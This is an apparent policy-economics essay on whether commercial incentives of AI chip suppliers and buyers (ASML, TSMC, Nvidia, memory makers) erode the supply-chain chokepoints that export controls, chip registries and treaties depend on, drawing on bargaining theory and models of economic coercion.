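# Do Suppliers' Incentives Undermine Compute Governance Built on Supply-Chain Chokepoints?

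## Compute governance and the chokepoints it depends on

Compute governance means overseeing or restricting artificial intelligence (AI) development through the chips and data centres it needs. Training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips working together, and very few companies can make those chips or the machines that print them. A government with authority over those companies can, in principle, find out who is building large AI systems and stop some of them from getting chips. Haydn Belfield and Shin-Shin Hua described how narrow this supply chain is, from the perspective of competition law, in *Compute and Antitrust* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). Sastry, Heim and colleagues made the first full case for governing AI through this supply chain in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

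A chokepoint is a step in the supply chain that one or a few firms control and that has no ready substitute. The firms that control chokepoints have their own commercial interests. A chipmaker that buys from a single machine supplier would like a second one, and a machine supplier with one dominant customer would like that customer to have rivals. If firms act on these interests for long enough, the chokepoints may weaken, which would undermine the governance schemes that depend on them.

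### From mirrors to data centres

Chipmakers print circuits by lithography, in which a machine projects a pattern of light onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical. Shorter wavelengths print finer circuits. The newest machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which glass absorbs, so they steer it with mirrors in a vacuum. The German company Carl Zeiss SMT is the only supplier of these mirrors. The light source comes from Cymer, a Californian firm that ASML bought in 2013. It makes the light by firing a powerful laser, built by the German firm Trumpf, at droplets of tin.

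ASML, a Dutch company, puts all this together and is the only firm that sells EUV machines, a position that took decades and billions of dollars to reach. It also sells the previous generation, immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. With repeated exposures, these can print chips down to about the "7 nanometre" class (the number is a generation label and no longer measures anything on the chip), though considerably less efficiently. In 2025 ASML sold 535 systems of all kinds and used 5,100 suppliers, according to its *2025 Annual Report*.

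Factories also need materials. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) lists Shin-Etsu Chemical and SUMCO as major suppliers of silicon wafers, and JSR and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo as important makers of light-sensitive coatings. All four companies are Japanese. Some chips need as many as 500 specialised chemicals, so a single missing input can stop production.

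The next step is the foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others. Taiwan's TSMC dominates, with 72% of foundry revenue in the first quarter of 2026, according to the market-research firm TrendForce. In the second quarter, Samsung of South Korea held 5.9% and China's SMIC 5.4%, according to TrendForce figures reported by Focus Taiwan. These figures cover chips of every generation, including the cheap, old ones in cars and appliances, so they are a rough guide to who can make the best AI chips.

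An AI processor is of little use without fast memory beside it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips, and SK Hynix and Samsung (both South Korean) and Micron (American) supply essentially all of it. Advanced packaging then joins the memory and processor into one unit, and TSMC does most of that too.

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the processors but owns none of the factories that make them. Its main competitor on the open market is AMD. The finished chips go into data centres, many of which belong to the largest cloud companies (Amazon, Microsoft and Google). AI developers often rent computing power from these companies instead of buying chips.

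### Measuring the concentration

Economists measure this kind of concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. It is 10,000 for a monopoly and close to zero for a market of many tiny firms. For high-bandwidth memory (HBM), shares of 57, 22 and 21% give 3,249 + 484 + 441 = 4,174, the figure Akimitsu (2026) reports in *Artificial Intelligence*. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. The table gives Akimitsu's figures for four steps, with the result of that division in the last column.

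| Step | Who leads | HHI | Equal-sized firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud infrastructure | Top three firms, 63% together | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Top firm, about 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Leading-edge lithography | ASML, 100% | 10,000 | 1.0 |

US competition agencies treat a market that scores above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Cloud scores below that threshold, and everything upstream of it in the table (nearer the raw inputs) scores far above it. The scores are lower bounds because Akimitsu does not square the shares of small firms that sources lump together. The cloud score uses revenue as a proxy for computing capacity. The lithography score is 10,000 because Akimitsu defines that market as EUV, which only one firm sells. Counting immersion DUV as a partial substitute would lower the score, and how well it substitutes for EUV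 matters a great deal for China.

Western governments and their allies do not control all the chokepoints. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in chips, and Akimitsu's index for it is 9,804.

### Why concentration makes compute governable

Sastry and colleagues name four properties that make compute easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI. It is detectable, because large training runs need big, power-hungry buildings. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. It is quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and look up their speed. Its supply chain is also very concentrated, which supports the other three properties because chips are much easier to count or withhold when they all come from a few factories. Sastry and colleagues also estimated that AI chips for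 data centres made up less than 1% of high-end chips in 2022, and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips, so rules aimed at them would not affect ordinary computing.

Among compute governance proposals, export controls depend most directly on supply-chain concentration, since a ban on sales works only while the buyer has no other supplier. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and it relies on allies to restrict chipmaking machines as well. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) compares the chip supply chain with nuclear trade. Each of the sensitive goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group monitors has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while several steps in the chip chain have only one. The key companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, whose governments form the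 coalition on which most current schemes depend.

Compliance with export controls also needs checking after the sale. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines methods that could be ready in about a year for confirming where chips are, who has them and how they are being used. Exporters or auditors would do much of this work, which assumes that a government can instruct the exporter.

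A chip registry, which records who holds which advanced chips, depends on chokepoints in a similar way. Belfield thinks reports from six companies would be enough to start one: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. The registry fails to the extent that other factories make chips that nobody records. Sastry and colleagues call these "ghost chips", and in 2024 they thought it would be very hard for anyone to build a plant that could make them near the state of the art.

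Recording chips as they leave the factory matters because finding them later is difficult. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites work by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller known firms and unidentified owners.

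On-chip monitoring would go further by building oversight into the hardware. A chip might count its own calculations, prove its location, or stop working unless an authority renews its licence. The designer and the foundry have to include such a feature, and a buyer who can get an equally good chip without it will presumably do so. These mechanisms are also unfinished. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty governance mechanisms by readiness, with export controls usable now, registries near-term, and on-chip counting of calculations still requiring research and development.

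The most ambitious proposals are international treaties that would cap or halt the training of the most powerful systems. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight of them and sorted their measures into three tasks: preventing misuse of chips that inspectors already monitor, ensuring that new chips go only to monitored facilities, and finding hidden data centres. The second task is the one that depends directly on the narrow supply chain. They consider it technically solvable today, because in the worst case governments could halt production at the handful of plants involved. The search for hidden data centres uses satellites, power records and informants, and would work much the same however many firms made chips. It has to happen only once, when the treaty starts, if every new chip goes to a monitored facility, but it has to continue indefinitely if new suppliers appear beyond the treaty's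 reach. Koopmanschap and Barten also expect this search to be the first of the three tasks to become unworkable as AI training needs less computing power.

### Preserving the concentration, or planning for its loss

If compute governance depends on a narrow supply chain, governments might try to keep it narrow. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), published in August by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that works on the dangers of advanced AI, calls the present concentration "a governance asset that should be actively preserved". Barnett argues that preserving it would keep options open. Governments may not want to restrain AI today, but if they ever do, they will need to know where new chips go, which is much easier than tracking down chips already sold. Barnett recommends using export controls on chipmaking equipment and, at a minimum, letting that equipment spread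 only to countries likely to accept inspection later.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, gives a reason to be stricter about chipmaking machines than about chips. An AI chip is useful for a few years, but a factory can produce chips for many years, and a country could join the agreement, build up a chip industry and then withdraw.

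In April 2026 Ansari had already warned that the concentration of the supply chain may not last. China is investing heavily to escape its dependence, and an architecture that ignores this "is building on a foundation it cannot control". Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and that another 4 years would pass before enough chips in use carried them. Work begun in 2026 would therefore take effect between late 2031 and 2034, and only if the few firms that would have to install the mechanisms still dominate supply by then.

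Belfield was less worried in 2025, and thought the concentration was unlikely to change for the foreseeable future. It took decades and trillions of dollars to build, and several near-monopolies still earn high margins even though other companies have tried to compete with them. This is decent evidence that entry is hard, but weaker evidence that it will stay hard, because high margins give customers a reason to fund an alternative, and an entrant backed by the incumbent's biggest customer has a better chance than one working alone.

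### What counts as erosion

The question is whether suppliers' and customers' commercial incentives erode the chokepoints, and if so, at which steps and how quickly. Erosion needs to be measured in three ways because a change on one measure may come with little change on the others.

The simplest measure is the number of independent suppliers at a step. TSMC already makes chips in Arizona, which gives its customers a second location but not a second supplier. Intel, which also has factories there, would be a second supplier.

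A new supplier's location matters more for governance than the number of suppliers. If an independent foundry in Arizona matched TSMC, TSMC would lose some bargaining power to Nvidia, but Washington could require the new foundry to report its output, admit inspectors, build in a monitoring feature or refuse a customer. The registry would only need to add one supplier. If the same foundry were in Shanghai, Washington could not enforce any of those orders. Chinese developers and anyone else the United States had turned away could buy freely, and the chips would not be registered unless Beijing agreed. The concentration index would not reflect this difference. It would fall from 10,000 to 6,800 if either foundry took a fifth of a market that one firm had held alone.

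The Arizona case is erosion inside the coalition, and the Shanghai case is erosion outside it. Erosion inside the coalition can still do harm. While ASML is the only source of EUV machines, a ban needs the Dutch government's cooperation. If a Japanese company began selling them too, the ban would also need Tokyo's cooperation, and either government could undo it. What counts as inside also depends on the regime. Under US export controls, a Chinese factory is outside by definition. The regime Barnett has in mind could rest on an agreement between the United States and China, under which inspectors would visit the Shanghai plant like any other.

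The remaining measure is whether the newcomer matches the leader in quality and volume, which reaching the market first does not ensure. Intel and Samsung both had 2-nanometre products on the market in the first quarter of 2026, while TSMC's first was not due until the third, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). Yet TSMC held 73% of the pure-foundry market in both the first and second quarters, according to Counterpoint Research's *global semiconductor foundry market share*, and Samsung's main task was still to raise its yield, the proportion of chips that work.

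How good a rival supplier must be to undermine compute governance depends on the policy's goal. Export controls meant to keep China some years behind can still work if a Chinese supplier makes slower chips in modest numbers. A treaty meant to stop anyone from training a dangerous system is much easier to undermine, because a determined government could make up for worse chips by using more of them.

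## Bargaining theory: when a firm gains by creating a rival to its customer or supplier

Firms on either side of a chokepoint have to agree on a price, and each gets a better price if it can replace the other. ASML sells to TSMC, TSMC sells to Nvidia, and Nvidia sells to the cloud companies, so most firms in the AI chip supply chain bargain with both suppliers and customers.

Economists have studied this problem at least since 1952, when John Kenneth Galbraith coined the term "countervailing power" for the ability of large buyers to force down their suppliers' prices. Snyder (2008) surveys the later research in *Countervailing Power* and notes that economists still have no single standard model of a few large sellers bargaining with a few large buyers. Results therefore depend a good deal on the assumptions, which most researchers chose with supermarkets in mind.

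### Outside options

An outside option is what a party would get if a negotiation failed. Suppose a supplier and a buyer can earn $90 million together and nothing apart. With equal bargaining power, they would take $45 million each. Now suppose the supplier could get $30 million by selling to someone else instead.

Economists have two common ways of working out how that 30 affects what the supplier gets. One gives each party its fallback plus half of whatever remains, so the supplier gets 30 plus half of 60, which is 60. *Countervailing Power and Dynamic Efficiency* (Inderst and Wey, 2010) uses the other, the "outside option principle". Under this principle, the buyer ignores a threat to give up 45 in order to collect 30, because the supplier would be bluffing, and the supplier still gets 45. If the alternative were worth 50, the buyer would have to pay exactly 50.

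Chen and Ding (2013), in *Downstream Competition and the Effects of Buyer Power*, distinguish inside options from outside options. An inside option is what a party gets while the two sides disagree, whereas an outside option only limits which agreements are possible. A foundry has an inside option if it can keep selling to a second customer during a dispute with its largest one, and even a mediocre second customer strengthens its bargaining position. If the foundry would have to drop its largest customer for good to serve another, it has only an outside option, and a weak alternative doesn't help it.

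### What a supplier gains from a second buyer

For three or more parties, economists often use the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953. It credits each party with the amount by which a venture's value rises when that party joins, averaged over every possible order in which the parties could join one at a time.

Suppose a supplier and its leading buyer can create 90 in value together, the supplier and a rival buyer can create 60, and all three can create 100. The rival adds only 10 to the total because the two buyers mostly compete for the same customers. Without the supplier, the buyers can create nothing. The three firms can join in six possible orders.

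| Order of joining | Supplier adds | Leader adds | Rival adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier, leader, rival | 0 | 90 | 10 |
| Supplier, rival, leader | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| Leader, supplier, rival | 90 | 0 | 10 |
| Leader, rival, supplier | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Rival, supplier, leader | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Rival, leader, supplier | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **58.3** | **28.3** | **13.3** |

With the leader as its only buyer, the supplier would get 45. With both buyers it gets 58.3, while the leader's share falls from 45 to 28.3. The supplier gains 13.3 although the total rises by only 10, because part of its gain comes from the leader's share.

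The supplier gains one sixth of the value it could create with the rival alone, plus one third of what the rival adds to the total. Here that is 10 plus 3.3. A rival that added nothing to the total would still be worth 10 to the supplier solely because it improves the supplier's bargaining position against the leader.

This can make it profitable to spend more on a rival than the rival is worth to the industry. The supplier and the rival together gain 26.7, so they would be willing to spend up to that much to start the rival, although it adds only 10 to the total. The leader loses 16.7 and would be willing to spend something to stop them.

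Creating a weak rival may not be worthwhile. If the supplier and the rival could create only 10 on their own, and all three together 91, the supplier would get 47, a gain of 2, which would not justify help that cost 5. Under the outside option principle, the supplier would gain nothing. Creating competition among its customers is therefore worthwhile for a supplier only when the rival is credible, meaning that the supplier could do a large part of its business with the rival if it had to. A supplier might still back a weak buyer that it expected to grow, and Nvidia's support for smaller cloud companies is the obvious case to check this against.

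### How suppliers respond to powerful buyers

The Shapley value measures how much the supplier can gain but doesn't describe the methods it would use. Economists have modelled several.

*Strategic Manufacturer Response to a Dominant Retailer* (Geylani, Dukes and Srinivasan, 2007) models a manufacturer that sells through two competing retailers. The dominant retailer can dictate its own wholesale price, but the manufacturer sets the price for the weak one. The manufacturer charges the weak retailer more, so it earns more on each sale there, and then uses joint promotions and advertising to move shoppers to that retailer.

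*Dominant Retailers and the Countervailing-Power Hypothesis* (Chen 2003) models a supplier that sells to one large retailer and many small ones. As the large retailer's bargaining power grows, the supplier keeps less of the profit on sales through that retailer. It then has more reason to sell through the small retailers, so it cuts their wholesale price.

This result depends on the supplier's outside option. Chen assumed that if talks with the large retailer failed, nobody would sell the product. Christou and Papadopoulos (2015), in *The countervailing power hypothesis in the dominant firm-competitive fringe model*, let the small retailers keep selling, and found that the large retailer's power might then have no effect on prices, because the supplier could make up whatever it lost in the talks through a better outside option.

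Matsushima and Yoshida (2016), in *The countervailing power hypothesis when dominant retailers function as sales promoters*, study a middle case. Without the large retailer, the small retailers keep selling but total demand shrinks, because some shoppers only trusted or knew about the product through the large retailer. Chen's effect then returns, and a stronger large retailer leads the supplier to cut the small retailers' wholesale price, so they sell more. The small retailers also sell more when demand would fall further without the large retailer.

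TSMC's relationship with Nvidia looks more like this middle case than either extreme. If Nvidia stopped ordering, some AI developers would switch to AMD's chips, which TSMC also makes, but others rely on Nvidia's software and would buy less for a while. A supplier in that position has some reason to give smaller customers better terms.

A supplier can also use its prices to bring in a customer that would not otherwise exist. *Price Discrimination in Input Markets* (Herweg and Müller, 2010) models a monopoly supplier, an established customer and a potential customer that must pay a fixed cost to enter. If the supplier can charge the two customers different prices, it offers the newcomer a discount just large enough to make entry worthwhile.

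As an example of their simplest version, suppose the established customer pays 50 a unit and buys 25 units. The newcomer has higher costs, 20 a unit, and must also spend 625 to get started. At an input price of 30 it would buy 25 units and break even, so the supplier charges it 30. The supplier's revenue rises from 1,250 to 2,000, even though the newcomer is less efficient. In this version the two customers sell in separate markets, but Herweg and Müller find that differential pricing also encourages entry when they compete. If the supplier had to charge everyone the same price, it would have to give the established customer the discount too, and would often prefer to keep the newcomer out.

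A supplier can also respond to a powerful buyer without building up a rival to it. Inderst and Wey find that larger buyers reduce a supplier's total profit but give it more reason to invest in lower costs or better quality. If a large buyer could leave and set up its own supply, improvements by the supplier make leaving less attractive, because the buyer's competitors would get a better input. Once the buyer's outside option fixes what it receives, the supplier keeps all the extra profit from any improvement. A chokepoint firm under pressure from its largest customer might therefore widen its technical lead, which would make a second supplier less likely.

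Smith and Thanassoulis (2009), in *Upstream Competition and Downstream Buyer Power*, describe an effect that favours large buyers. When several suppliers compete, each is unsure how much it will sell. If unit costs fall with volume, a supplier negotiating with a large buyer expects lower unit costs because that contract alone would bring a large volume, so it accepts a lower price. Suppliers then prefer technologies that strengthen this effect, and small buyers pay more.

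The difference comes mainly from the number of suppliers. Geylani and colleagues, Chen, and Matsushima and Yoshida all assume a single supplier, which fits ASML and nearly fits TSMC. Smith and Thanassoulis assume several, which fits high-bandwidth memory better, since three companies make it. So in theory, ASML and TSMC have a stronger reason than the memory makers to build up their customers' rivals.

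### When a supplier prefers fewer customers

In the Shapley example, the total rose when the rival joined. It may not rise if the buyers compete away each other's profits. *A Primer on Foreclosure* (Rey and Tirole, 2006) gives this as the reason a monopoly supplier may earn less when it has more customers.

Suppose a supplier sells an input to two firms, A and B, which turn it into identical products. Ideally, the supplier would sell each firm half the quantity a monopolist would sell. But once firm B has agreed to buy its half, the supplier and firm A can raise their joint profit by agreeing on more than half, because firm B bears part of the loss from the lower price. Firm B expects this and refuses to pay the monopoly price. If contracts are secret, the supplier can't credibly promise to limit its sales to each firm's rival, and the two firms end up producing as much as ordinary competitors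 would.

The problem gets worse as the number of buyers grows. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, and the supplier can make take-it-or-leave-it offers, its profit with n identical buyers is 4n/(n + 1)² of the monopoly level, or 89% with two buyers, 75% with three and 33% with ten.

A supplier can gain from a stronger bargaining position only if it has to share the profit, because a supplier that can make take-it-or-leave-it offers already takes all of it. In the Shapley example, suppose the second buyer is identical to the leader, so that the supplier could create 90 with either of them, and competition reduces the total with both to 80. The supplier then gets 56.7, compared with 45 when it has only one buyer. Rey and Tirole cite a similar result by Caprice for a dominant supplier that faces an alternative supplier: more buyers shrink the industry's profit but give the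 dominant supplier a larger share of it.

Laboratory evidence on the commitment problem is mixed. Rey and Tirole describe an experiment by Martin and colleagues with one supplier and two buyers. When everyone could see the offers, or when the supplier owned one of the buyers, output and profit stayed close to the monopoly level. The theory implies that secret offers lead to higher output and lower profit, and this happened often but not always. When the supplier owned neither buyer, the buyers also got a share of the profit, whereas in theory they should get nothing.

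Two features of the chip industry probably weaken the problem. Rey and Tirole point out that a supplier with a visible capacity limit can reassure its buyers that it cannot flood the market, and a foundry with a full order book is such a supplier. The loss of profit is also smaller when the buyers' products are less alike, and Nvidia's and AMD's processors are not interchangeable, since developers would have to adapt their software to switch.

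Large fixed costs give a supplier a different reason to prefer a few big customers. In Chen and Ding's model, a large retailer promises to buy everything from one supplier, which lets the supplier build a larger plant with lower unit costs than it otherwise would. A leading-edge chip factory costs far more than any plant a retailer's supplier would build, so a foundry should value such commitments even more.

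However, the same fixed costs make it dangerous to lose a customer. Smith and Thanassoulis cite a British soft-drinks maker whose volumes fell by 10% after one round of contract negotiations in 2005. Its gross margin fell by about a fifth and its operating margin by nearly half. A supplier with that cost structure therefore wants more than one large customer.

*On the Effects of Downstream Entry* (Tyagi 1999) shows that a new downstream firm can reduce the industry's output and raise consumer prices under some demand conditions. Its examples include Intel selling processors to Compaq and IBM. This result probably does not give a supplier another reason to prefer downstream concentration. Output falls because the supplier raises its price when the new firm enters, and it would do so only if this were profitable. Consumers lose, and sometimes the established buyers do too.

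*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) gives a clearer example of a supplier that loses from competition among its customers. In the paper's economic model, a company provides a large AI model to two competing firms, which adapt ("fine-tune") it with their own data and sell the result. The provider charges for the fine-tuning and for each use of the adapted model. When the two firms compete harder on price, they sell more, which earns the provider more in usage fees. But their margins are thinner, so they spend less on fine-tuning, which lowers quality and reduces the provider's revenue from both fine-tuning and usage.

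If the firms also compete strongly on quality, the loss outweighs the gain and the provider earns less; otherwise it earns more. Tougher competition on quality, by contrast, always raises the provider's profit. The upstream firm here is an AI developer rather than a chipmaker, but the mechanism could apply to chips. Nvidia profits when its customers spend heavily on new data centres, so a price war that left the cloud companies unable to afford that spending would hurt it.

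### When a buyer pays for a second supplier

The Shapley example also holds with the roles of buyer and supplier reversed. If a buyer can create 90 in value with its usual supplier, 60 with a new supplier and 100 with both, it gains 13.3 from the new supplier's arrival.

In Michael Katz's classic 1987 model, a buyer can threaten to sponsor a new supplier or make the input itself, and a large buyer's threat is more credible because it can spread the fixed cost over more units. Suppose an alternative source costs 100 to set up and then produces parts at 6 each, while the existing supplier charges 10. A buyer that needs 20 parts would pay 220 through the alternative and 200 to the existing supplier, so its threat is not credible. A buyer that needs 50 would pay 400 through the alternative and 500 to the existing supplier, so the supplier has to cut its price to 8 to keep that buyer.

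In this example, the threat of an alternative source is enough to get the buyer its discount, so nobody builds one and the supplier remains a monopolist. Similarly, customers of a chokepoint supplier may have good reason to want a competitor but never create one, as long as the supplier can buy them off.

Smith and Thanassoulis object that creating a new supplier may be too expensive for even the largest buyer. The objection looks strong for EUV lithography, given what it cost ASML to develop. A buyer's threat to create a rival is more plausible at the foundry step, where Samsung and Intel already have advanced factories and a customer would only have to help them catch up.

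Ellingsen and Miettinen (2025), in *Markets, Contracts, or Firms?*, compare what a buyer gains from a second supplier with the cost of duplicating the equipment. In their model, a buyer sometimes wants a special job done that is worth more than the supplier's ordinary work. If there is one independent supplier, it and the buyer lose some of the extra value in haggling and split the rest. If there are two, competition between them gives the buyer all the extra value.

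Suppose the extra value is 100 and haggling wastes a fifth of it. The buyer keeps 40 with one supplier and 100 with two, so a second supplier is worth up to 60 each time such a job comes up. The buyer can therefore gain by subsidising several suppliers. But if the equipment is expensive enough, duplicating it isn't worthwhile, and at most one supplier remains active. The buyer then either signs a long-term agreement with that supplier or takes over the equipment and employs the supplier directly.

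Buyers have a further reason to look elsewhere when their supplier also competes with them. Rey and Tirole discuss AT&T, which separated from its equipment-making arm in 1995. The regional telephone companies bought much of their equipment from that arm and were about to compete with AT&T in telephone service. They had reason to fear that the arm would favour its parent, and might have taken their orders to other manufacturers. In such a case the supplier can earn more by splitting up than by using its position against its customers. TSMC designs no chips of its own, so its customers don't have this reason to leave. Samsung and Intel sell products that compete with those of some customers they would like to win.

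### Why a monopolist might invite a competitor

A customer that builds its product around someone else's chip spends money on design, software and testing that it cannot recover. The chipmaker can then raise the price. Customers expect this and may not adopt the chip, which leaves the chipmaker worse off than if it could have promised a fair price.

*Second-Sourcing as a Commitment* (Farrell and Gallini, 1988) shows that a monopolist can gain by arranging its own future competition when customers would otherwise refuse to adopt its product for fear of high prices later. Suppose a chip costs nothing to make and is worth 50 to a customer in each of two years, but adopting it costs the customer 60. The monopolist will charge the full 50 in the second year, so the customer would lose 10 even if the chip were free in the first, and there is no sale. If the monopolist instead licenses a second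 manufacturer that starts in year two and drives the price down to zero, the customer can expect 50 of free value that year and will pay up to 40 in the first. The monopolist can then earn 40 instead of nothing.

If adoption cost only 40, the monopolist could earn 60 without a competitor by charging 10 in the first year and 50 in the second. This matches Farrell and Gallini's general finding that inviting competition raises a monopolist's profit when customers' setup costs are large, and typically makes no difference when they are small.

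Andrea Shepard's 1987 work on licensing concerns the same worry about being locked in, in this case to a supplier that might let quality slip. She drew on the semiconductor industry, where the trade press and analysts attributed second sourcing to the innovating firm's wish to expand demand for its product. In the best-known case, IBM demanded a second source for Intel's processors, which brought in AMD.

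Mukherjee (2004), in *Strategic second sourcing in a vertical structure*, found that a monopolist may license a competitor even when customers have no such worries. A second supplier lowers the price of the input, and the lower price can attract a new downstream firm, which adds to demand for the input. The model has one established customer and one potential customer that must pay a fixed cost to enter. The monopolist charges the second supplier a licence fee equal to all of its profit, so the monopolist receives the combined profit of both suppliers. Setting the model's demand parameter to 18 gives round numbers.

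| Entry cost of the new customer | Profit without a second supplier | Profit with one |
|---|---|---|
| Below 9 (it enters either way) | 54 | 48 |
| Between 9 and 16 (it enters only if there is a second supplier) | 40.5 | 48 |
| Above 16 (it stays out either way) | 40.5 | 36 |

Licensing is profitable only in the middle row. If the new customer would enter the market anyway, or would not enter even with licensing, the second supplier only adds competition. Mukherjee assumes that licensing costs nothing and that the second supplier can then make the input just as cheaply. Neither assumption is realistic for EUV machines or leading-edge chips, because engineers and specialised subcontractors hold much of the knowledge.

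By these arguments, second sourcing is most likely when a technology is new and customers still have to choose it. ASML's and TSMC's customers committed themselves some time ago, so the two firms have less incentive to reassure them with a second source.

### Who pays for the entrant

Suppose a new supplier would cost 100 to set up and would save each of ten buyers 15. The buyers would save 150 in total, so the project is worthwhile. But each buyer would save its 15 whether or not it contributed, and none would pay 100 alone. This creates a free-rider problem, in which every buyer waits for the others to pay and the new supplier is never set up.

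The problem is worse if the buyers compete with each other. A buyer that pays for the entrant also lowers its competitors' costs, and competition may then force it to pass its own saving on to consumers. It could ask for exclusive supply in return for its money, but an entrant with one customer may never reach the volume it needs to be efficient.

Free-riding is less of a problem when buyers are concentrated. If one buyer accounted for 80% of the purchases in the example, it would save 120 and could pay the full 100 itself. Inderst and Wey, citing Fumagalli and Motta, note that dominant buyers can overcome free-riding, though arguably only in highly concentrated industries. The AI chip supply chain is highly concentrated. TSMC is large enough among foundries to fund a new equipment maker for its own benefit, and Nvidia is large enough among chip designers to fund a foundry. Buyers can also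 pay jointly, as chipmakers did in 2012 when they invested in ASML's development of EUV, although that money strengthened the leading supplier.

An established supplier can exploit free-riding as well. Rasmusen and colleagues showed in 1991 that a monopolist can sign exclusive contracts with some of its buyers so that too few remain free to support an entrant. Each buyer accepts a modest payment for signing because it ignores the harm to the other buyers.

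The same problem affects suppliers that want to strengthen a customer's rival. If Micron spent money on making AMD a stronger competitor to Nvidia, SK Hynix and Samsung would also get a better alternative customer without paying for it. A monopoly supplier such as ASML has no competitors that would share the benefit.

### What tests of buyer power found

If these theories are right, a large buyer should get a better price mainly when it can buy elsewhere. The best evidence comes from Britain, where the Competition Commission collected the prices that supermarkets had negotiated with suppliers over several years. Smith and Thanassoulis report that very large retailers paid about 19% less than very small ones for secondary brands and own-label goods, which a retailer can easily get from another supplier. For leading brands, each of which has a single owner, the quantity ordered made little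 or no difference to the price.

Ellison and Snyder found much the same for antibiotics. Large buyers got significant discounts on generic drugs, which several firms make, but no significant discount on drugs still under patent. Reviewers disagree about the findings of a third study, by Sorensen, of the prices insurers pay hospitals. Snyder reports that it found discounts for larger insurers where hospitals competed. Smith and Thanassoulis report that it found that competition between hospitals lowered prices but the insurer's size had no effect.

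Older studies compared whole industries and often found that suppliers earned less where their buyers were more concentrated, according to Snyder. These studies could not separate the effect of a buyer's size from the effect of having alternatives. In a laboratory experiment by Normann, Ruffle and Snyder, large buyers got a discount only when the gains from trade per unit shrank as the quantity grew, as happens, for example, when a supplier's unit costs rise with output.

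An EUV machine is much more like a patented drug than a supermarket's own-label milk. If the pattern carries over, TSMC's size gives it less leverage over ASML than one might expect, and TSMC would gain a lot from a second supplier. The studies suggest that buyers have a motive to create a rival supplier, but they provide little evidence of how often buyers do so, because alternative suppliers already existed in each study.

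### When the theory predicts erosion

These incentives produce a new firm only if several conditions hold at once. The newcomer must come fairly close to matching the incumbent, or the sponsor gains very little. The sponsor must be large enough for its own gain to cover the newcomer's fixed cost, unless it can find partners who will share that cost. When the newcomer is a buyer, competition among the buyers must not destroy more profit than the supplier gains from its larger share. When the newcomer is a supplier, the incumbent must be unable to keep its customers by cutting its price, as in Katz's model, or by making a credible promise about future prices.

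Cloud computing meets these conditions most easily. A new cloud company can buy the same chips as an old one, so it becomes a credible rival as soon as it has them, and Nvidia can help it without waiting for anyone else to contribute. Cloud computing is also the least concentrated step, and the one on which chip governance depends least. EUV lithography meets the conditions least easily, because the fixed cost is enormous and ASML could respond to any serious project by offering its sponsors better terms. The foundry step is in between. TSMC may not be able to keep customers by cutting prices, because a customer worried about a capacity shortage or a war over Taiwan wants a second supplier whatever TSMC charges.

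Most of these models have a few stages that don't correspond to specific lengths of time, so they can suggest whether a firm would pay to create a rival, but not whether the rival would take three years or twenty to become good.

None of these models includes the new firm's country. The supplier in the Shapley example gains 13.3 whether its new customer is in Arizona or Shanghai, and a buyer in Katz's model considers only what the alternative costs. A government that covers an entrant's fixed cost makes that entrant cheaper to sponsor than others, and governments that have lost access to the existing supplier have the strongest reason to do so.

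## Models of states: how using a chokepoint encourages substitutes

Governments also bargain over chokepoints, usually for a change of policy rather than a better price. In 1945 the economist Albert Hirschman described how Nazi Germany had arranged its trade to gain leverage over its neighbours. His measure of how far a country depended on a few trading partners was a forerunner of the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. Economists then mostly left the subject to political scientists until recently.

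In *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) model a dominant state (a "hegemon") that threatens to withhold an input, and foreign governments that prepare for the threat in advance.

### How the coercion model works

The model has three stages. First, every government sets taxes and subsidies on its own firms and cannot change them later. Then the dominant state makes each foreign firm a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The firm can pay the state, change whom it buys from, or lose access to the input. Finally, the firms accept or refuse, and production takes place.

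The dominant state has no legal authority over foreign firms, so the most it can demand is the difference between what a firm earns with the input and what it would earn without it. Clayton and colleagues define the state's power as this difference.

The main example is payment systems. Banks in each country can combine an American service with a domestic one. The American service works better the more banks use it worldwide, and the domestic service works better the more domestic banks use it. If everyone relies on the American service, the domestic one stays small and works poorly, so losing the American one does more harm. The dominant state increases that harm by pressing foreign banks to use more of its service and less of their own.

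Suppose a country's firms earn 100 when they use the foreign input freely. If they lost it, they would earn 40, because nobody has developed the home substitute. The dominant state can therefore demand up to 60, leaving the firms with 40. If the government had kept the foreign input out from the start and steered its firms to the home substitute, they would earn 60.

| Situation | Target country keeps | Dominant state collects | Total |
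|---|---|---|---|
| Free use, no threats | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Free use, then the largest possible demand | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Target gives up the foreign input in advance | 60 | 0 | 60 |
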